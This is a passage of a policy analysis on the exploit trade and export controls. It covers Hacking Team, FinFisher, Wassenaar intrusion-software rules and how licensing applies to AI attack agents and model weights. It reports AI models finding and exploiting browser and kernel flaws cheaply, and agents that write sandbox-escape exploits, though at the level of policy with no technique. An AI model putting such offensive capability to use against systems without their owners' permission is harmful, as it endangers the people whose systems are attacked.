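Exploits that the government buys often never go through the process. Under the charter, a non-disclosure agreement with a private seller may limit what the government can reveal. A seller can also let an agency use an exploit without explaining how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company, reportedly Azimuth, to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. The bureau then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The process also does not cover flaws that a contractor has found but not yet sold to any agency.

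The American government could refuse to sign contracts that forbid disclosure, or accept such a term only for a fixed period, perhaps a year. Sellers would charge more, since an exploit that may stop working on a known date is worth less to their other customers. But the government is one of the largest buyers, so many sellers would probably agree. Some would turn to less demanding governments instead.

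### What cheap discovery does to the trade

AI has made it much cheaper to find some flaws that brokers would once have paid well for. The security company Xint tested seven publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The flaw was not in the models' training data. Early in 2026 the best model ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July, and another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24 in September (Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*). Xint sells AI flaw-finding, and its test covered only one flaw. A full Chrome attack also needs further flaws to get from the browser into the rest of the computer, so the $4.24 is not directly comparable with the price of a $1.5m exploit.

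Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells AI that finds and repairs flaws, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that discovery is not becoming a commodity, citing brokers' offers of up to $9m for a smartphone exploit chain. But $9m was already Crowdfense's maximum in 2024, before the models of 2026 existed, and a price that the broker has not changed is poor evidence of what AI has done since.

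OpenAI's Linux results are more informative. Its unreleased model exploited 948 kernel flaws at under $1,300 each, while Crowdfense's list offers $100,000 for an exploit that gives full control of a Linux machine. Many of the 948 may not meet Crowdfense's standard, and no broker wants hundreds of them. Even so, a price about 77 times the cost of production will not last once several sellers have such a model. Restrictions on the best models may delay this, since few researchers who sell to brokers could pass OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks.

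Prices also depend on how long an exploit lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to an agency and that the maker has a 5% chance of fixing the flaw in any month. It lasts 20 months on average, so the agency should pay up to

20 × $100,000 = $2m

If AI helps defenders find flaws faster and the monthly chance rises to 20%, the average life falls to five months and the most the agency should pay falls to $500,000. But the agency would need four exploits to cover the same 20 months, so it could still spend $2m. Brokers might then sell more exploits at lower prices and earn as much as before. Exploits for locked-down phones would probably hold their price longest, because they need several difficult flaws that work together.

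Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace at which flaws are found and exploited. *Google* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely. Such flaws are among those that brokers want most. People in the trade disagree about where this leads, and *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for the security firm Margin Research, calls the future of the offensive market one of the industry's most hotly debated topics.

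If exploits lasted only months, buyers would have less reason to save them for a few important targets and might use them quickly and widely. Sellers would find payment in instalments less attractive and a bounty from the software's maker more attractive. The outcome depends heavily on how quickly makers can release fixes and users install them, because an exploit still works if the maker knows about the flaw but has not repaired it.

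Governments would also have a stronger case for disclosure, since a Chinese or Russian agency could soon use AI to find the same flaws that an American agency had found with it. The annual review of flaws kept secret would then be too slow. If flaws lasted five months on average, most of the secret ones would be public or repaired before the board looked at them again.

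## Hacking Team, FinFisher and export licences for intrusion software

Exploit brokers and spyware vendors often sell to foreign governments, so the state where a vendor operates can require it to get permission before each sale. Export licensing restricts what firms may sell, including firms that nobody has accused of anything, whereas the Entity List restricts what blacklisted firms may buy. Under item-based licensing, a government publishes a list of goods, software and technical information, and a company must name the buyer and the intended use before exporting a listed item. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. They seldom hear about sales of unlisted items.

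### What the 2013 controls cover

Most national export control lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which military and dual-use items to control. The members include the United States, Russia and almost all EU countries. Israel is not a member but uses the same list of dual-use items. Each state makes its own licensing decisions.

In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software". A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, it avoids detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeats protective measures, such as the sandbox that stops a web page from reaching the rest of a computer. Second, it extracts or alters data, or makes another program run instructions from outside.

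The list does not control intrusion software itself. If it did, a traveller with an infected phone might break the law by boarding a plane. The controls apply to the things around it:

| American classification | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems and equipment specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed for the same purposes |
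| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing either of the above |
| 4E001.a | Technical information for developing, producing or using any of the above |
| 4E001.c | Technical information for developing intrusion software |

For Pegasus, the controls would cover the servers and software that a police force uses to infect phones and collect their data, but not the copy on a victim's phone. Access Now blamed some of the confusion about the rules on this difference between the definition of intrusion software and the list of controlled items.

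The control list does not mention exploits. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (2026) reports that some governments consider exploit sales covered, as does a company that sells exploits to governments and spyware makers. The controls do not apply to software and information that are already public.

### Why researchers opposed the American draft

The United States proposed its version in May 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials planned to refuse most applications for tools that included zero-day exploits.

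A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's program might have needed a licence to warn the only people able to fix it. To convince the company, she would have to explain how an exploit for the flaw works, and that explanation could count as technical information for developing intrusion software. International companies faced the same problem with their own staff, because American law treats showing controlled information to a foreign colleague as an export, even in an office in the United States. Penetration testers expected to need licences for ordinary work with foreign clients.

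In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, told the industry that the United States would not apply the controls and would try to have them deleted, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. The other members would not delete them but agreed to narrow them. The original text covered the "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it, which could describe many ordinary security products. The current text refers to "command and control" instead. In 2017 the members also added notes exempting vulnerability disclosure (sharing a flaw with those responsible for fixing it) and cyber incident response (sharing information about an attack with those dealing with it).

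These notes exempt technical information but not software. The Texan researcher can now explain the flaw she found, but a company exporting an attack product cannot rely on the exemption. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper, finds signs that some governments use the controls to regulate advanced penetration-testing tools. Testers also remain unsure how the rules apply to jobs in which they write an exploit to test a client but never report the flaw to the software's maker.

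The researchers were right about the American draft, but European practice suggests that the entries themselves need not stop routine research. EU states began applying them at the end of 2014 and reported 7 to 25 licences or applications a year for intrusion-software systems from 2015 to 2022. Requiring licences for ordinary bug reports would have produced thousands a year.

### The American rule since 2022

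The Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. It requires a licence for nearly every country but then removes the requirement for most sales through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. A firm can therefore sell a controlled testing tool to a private company in France without applying. With some carve-outs, the exception does not cover:

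- any buyer in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea
- government buyers in countries of concern, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates
- private buyers in a smaller group that includes China and Russia, though banks, insurers and hospitals there can still qualify
- any buyer anywhere, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

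The last condition directly addresses the dual-use problem, but it depends on what the seller knows, and a seller that does not ask for proof of ownership will know little. American exporters are not allowed to ignore obvious warning signs, but an ordinary sign-up form reveals few.

Many commercial attack tools also encrypt their traffic, and older American encryption rules already required licences for selling them to many foreign governments. This is one reason Cobalt Strike's owners had to control where it went even before 2022.

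Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2022 rule has stopped any sale. The department's public trade reports give details only for the largest categories of exports. A 2025 law requires a fuller annual report to Congress, but the public will see only totals.

### The EU regulation of 2021

EU law makes the Wassenaar list binding on all member states, and national authorities issue the licences. The 2021 version of the Dual-Use Regulation added a "catch-all" for unlisted tools specially designed for covert surveillance. A company needs a licence to export such a tool if officials tell it that the tool may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company's own checks point to such a use, it has to notify the authorities, who then decide whether the export needs a licence.

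Several kinds of sale escape close scrutiny:

- Sending spyware from one EU country to another needs no licence, because the EU has left it off its list of especially sensitive items.
- The regulation's human rights criteria apply to sales to armed forces, security forces and similar bodies, so a sale to a private company that hacks on a government's behalf may avoid them.
- A company can say it was not aware of any abuse. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned of this loophole when the Commission drafted its guidance, under which a theoretical risk of abuse is not enough to trigger the catch-all.

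As of March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann knew of no case in which an authority or an exporter had used the catch-all. Attack tools built for testing networks would probably fall outside it anyway, because they are not designed to watch people.

### Hacking Team and the licence that Italy gave and withdrew

Hacking Team, founded in Milan in 2003, sold spyware called Remote Control System to police forces and intelligence agencies. It was one of the few early spyware vendors with venture capital. Two Italian funds invested about €1.5m in 2007.

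In autumn 2014, before any scandal and shortly before the new controls took effect, Italy's economic development ministry froze Hacking Team's exports over human rights concerns. The company lobbied officials, and the ministry soon lifted the freeze. In 2015 it gave Hacking Team a global licence, which allowed sales to a long list of countries without a separate application for each customer.

In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, contracts and source code. The files documented sales to security agencies in Ethiopia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Sudan, among others. Italy withdrew the company's global export licence in spring 2016. Hacking Team could still sell within the EU, but it needed approval for each sale elsewhere.

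The licensing rule did almost nothing to restrain the company until the public learned who its customers were. Officials knew enough to freeze its exports in 2014, but then let them resume. The rule did allow the ministry to act quickly once it wanted to, without having to prove a crime. But the leak probably did more commercial damage than the withdrawal of the licence. Security companies could study the leaked code and detect the spyware, and Hacking Team had to ask its customers to stop using it while it rebuilt the product.

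Hacking Team lost much of its business after the leak, but new money kept it going. A Cypriot firm linked to a Saudi investor bought 20% of the company, and in 2019 the security company InTheCyber bought Hacking Team and renamed it Memento Labs. Memento was still selling spyware a decade after the leak. In October 2025 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported finding Memento's new spyware, Dante, while investigating attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was his company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version.

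### FinFisher and the missing licence

FinFisher, a Munich company that grew out of the British-German Gamma Group, sold a similar product called FinSpy. According to Bromley and Maletta, it reportedly moved this work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement after the controls came in. The German government said it had licensed no exports of intrusion software since 2015.

FinSpy nevertheless turned up in 2017 on a fake website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. Technical analysis suggested that its makers had built that copy after the licence requirement began. In July 2019 Reporters Without Borders, the news site netzpolitik.org and two legal campaign groups filed a criminal complaint. In October 2020 investigators searched 15 homes and offices in and around Munich, as well as a connected company in Romania. Prosecutors then moved to seize the proceeds of the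 alleged sales, and FinFisher and two related companies filed for insolvency. The filings became public in March 2022.

In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers, alleging that the company had sold its spyware to Turkey's intelligence service under a contract worth about €5m, signed in January 2015, and had used a Bulgarian company to hide the lack of a licence.

The licence rule was important in this case because it made the alleged sale a crime, which gave investigators grounds to search offices and seize money. But as far as is publicly known, no licensing official discovered the sale. Activists and researchers supplied the evidence, and without them Germany's record of granting no licences would have looked like a success.

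The seizure also put more money at risk than most civil cases do. German courts can generally confiscate the full price of an illegal sale, not just the profit. If the prosecutors' figure is right, this one contract was worth more than the $4.4m that NSO owed WhatsApp.

FinFisher's insolvency ended its business more decisively than the withdrawn licence ended Hacking Team's. Its engineers could still join other vendors, though, and existing customers may have kept using their copies of FinSpy for some time. Nobody has published counts of FinSpy infections before and after 2022 that would show how much surveillance the insolvency stopped.

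### Israel's shorter list and where vendors went

Israel's defence ministry can restrict a whole industry by changing the list of countries it allows exports to. In November 2021, weeks after the United States blacklisted NSO and Candiru, Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the number of permitted destinations for cyber exports from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico were among those removed. Most of the remaining countries were in Europe, and the others included the United States, India and Japan.

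The cut immediately ended legal sales to the countries removed from the list, and Israel did not need to prove any abuse, which makes it one of the strongest uses of licensing in this trade. QuaDream, a smaller rival of NSO, closed in 2023 after its sales faltered and researchers exposed its spyware. But the shorter list still included Greece and Italy, where later scandals showed that EU membership did little to prevent misuse. Serbia does not appear to have been on the published list, yet researchers found Pegasus there in 2026. Either the ministry had added Serbia or made an exception, or spyware from an older sale was still in use.

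Other Israelis had already built businesses beyond the ministry's reach, such as Intellexa, which operated from Greece, Cyprus and other countries. Israeli security researchers have also set up exploit firms in Barcelona. Some of them wanted a better life or lower taxes, so licensing does not explain every move. Wagner (2021) writes that some jurisdictions have chosen to become "export control havens" and suggests treating them much like tax havens.

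Bromley and Maletta located 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, 25 of them in Israel, Italy and India. All three countries apply the Wassenaar list, so most of the known makers already work under some form of licensing. Bromley and Maletta also note that other companies complied with the controls and did not relocate. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw the controls as an advantage because they could bring political and economic support from its government.

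### How well the EU controls work

*From Export Control to Unknown Exports*, published by CDT Europe in December 2025, examined how four EU countries enforce the regulation. It found major gaps in oversight, transparency and enforcement, and concluded that the EU was poorly equipped to stop spyware from spreading or to protect the people most at risk. National officials interviewed for the study said that foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and embassies were especially useful in judging a buyer. Smaller states may have no embassy in the buyer's country and no staff who understand the software.

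The EU's own statistics support the criticism of transparency. Only 14 of the 27 members supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022. The only year with refusals broken down by type is 2017, when members reported 16 licences and 13 denials for intrusion-software systems. If the 16 were all approvals, officials refused 45% of the applications:

13 ÷ (16 + 13) = 45%

That is evidence that some authorities do refuse licences. But it covers only the companies that applied, and one large exporter's repeated applications could account for much of it.

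Human Rights Watch (2026) reached a conclusion similar to CDT Europe's in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to Polish records, one or more firms sent telecommunications interception technology to Rwanda in 2023. Human Rights Watch also criticised Commission guidelines from January 2024 that separate data on types of technology from data on destinations. As a result, a reader can learn that a country exported intrusion software and that it exported surveillance tools to Rwanda, but not whether Rwanda received the intrusion software. The Commission said it attached great importance to the issue, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026). The Commission can begin evaluating the regulation from September 2026.

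Governments approved some of the worst sales. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar. Predator was already on the list of controlled items, so a better list would not have stopped that sale. In other cases nobody can establish who approved a sale. Novalpina said in 2019 that NSO had export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, and both governments denied it. Publishing each licence with its type, destination and kind of buyer would let journalists check such claims. Switzerland and Britain already publish enough detail to identify licences for surveillance tools, and Switzerland also reports refusals.

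### When an AI attack product needs a licence

An AI agent that attacks websites may not involve intrusion software. In the earlier bookshop example, there is no protective measure for the agent to defeat, and the agent does not hide from anything. An agent that writes an exploit to escape a browser's sandbox, however, does generate intrusion software, so a program specially designed to run such an agent probably falls under 4D004.

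Many products will do both. The words "specially designed" then matter a great deal, and officials have published little guidance on applying them to AI. A general-purpose language model can write exploits, but its developer did not design it specifically for that. A model trained further on exploit writing is much closer to the controlled category. Happe and colleagues observe that the agents, unlike older tools, have an open-ended range of actions, which makes it hard to classify a product by what it does.

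How the product reaches the customer matters as much as what it does. Under long-standing American guidance, using software on the seller's computers without downloading it is generally not an export of the software. Other governments disagree about this, and about who counts as the exporter, according to Bromley and Brockmann. The EU is working on common guidelines. For an American seller, the likely results are:

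| What the seller supplies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Hosted test of a foreign bank's own website | Probably not, as the software stays with the seller and the report tells the owner about its own flaws |
| Installed agent that writes browser exploits, for a private company in France | No, the cybersecurity exception applies |
| The same agent for the Saudi interior ministry | Yes |
| The same agent for a buyer known to attack without permission | Yes, in any country |
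| An agent that anyone can download free | No, published software is outside the rules |
| Software made for an ally's military hacking operations | Yes, under separate rules for military exports |

Export licensing therefore has little relevance to XBOW's hosted service, but Twenty would need approval if it began selling to allied forces. ARTEX, as its author first released it, would not have needed an American licence, even though it caused far more documented harm than XBOW's product.

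Hosting raises a harder problem when the customer is a government. A vendor could run an attack agent on its own servers, accept targets from a foreign police force and send back the stolen files without the controlled software ever crossing a border. Germany has controlled technical support for some exported surveillance tools since 2015, and Swiss law regulates security services that companies provide abroad. Such rules suit hacking as a service better than a list of controlled items does.

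### Model weights and access to models

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule containing the first American controls on model weights, the files that make up a trained AI model. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for close allies, but it did not apply to open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It does not appear to have issued a replacement for model weights.

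The rule would have been a poor control on hacking even if it had survived. It was based on the computing power used in training, so it could have covered a large model with modest hacking skills and missed a smaller one that a startup had trained for exploits. Its main value would have been in keeping the strongest models from being transferred to rivals, and it would not have affected an attacker using a downloaded Chinese model.

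In June 2026 the government controlled access instead, with an order on foreign nationals that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers used those models remotely, so the ordinary treatment of hosted software would not have restricted their access. The order took effect within days, much faster than a new entry on the control list could. A permanent version would have to specify how companies should check nationality and which foreign defenders could keep their access.

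China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export list, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban exports of core technology for models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other technologies would need a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the strongest models and agents as the main targets.

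The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Some exporters have had to register in advance since the day the draft was published, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

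These draft rules would do little about the ARTEX attacks, because an attacker could still use DeepSeek's models through its API or download the files that are already public. They might matter for later models, because a developer could need a licence to publish a much stronger one, and Beijing could then delay a release that would help criminals. The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but its officials would also weigh China's lead in AI and the popularity of its open models abroad, and they may care more about those than about break-ins in other countries.
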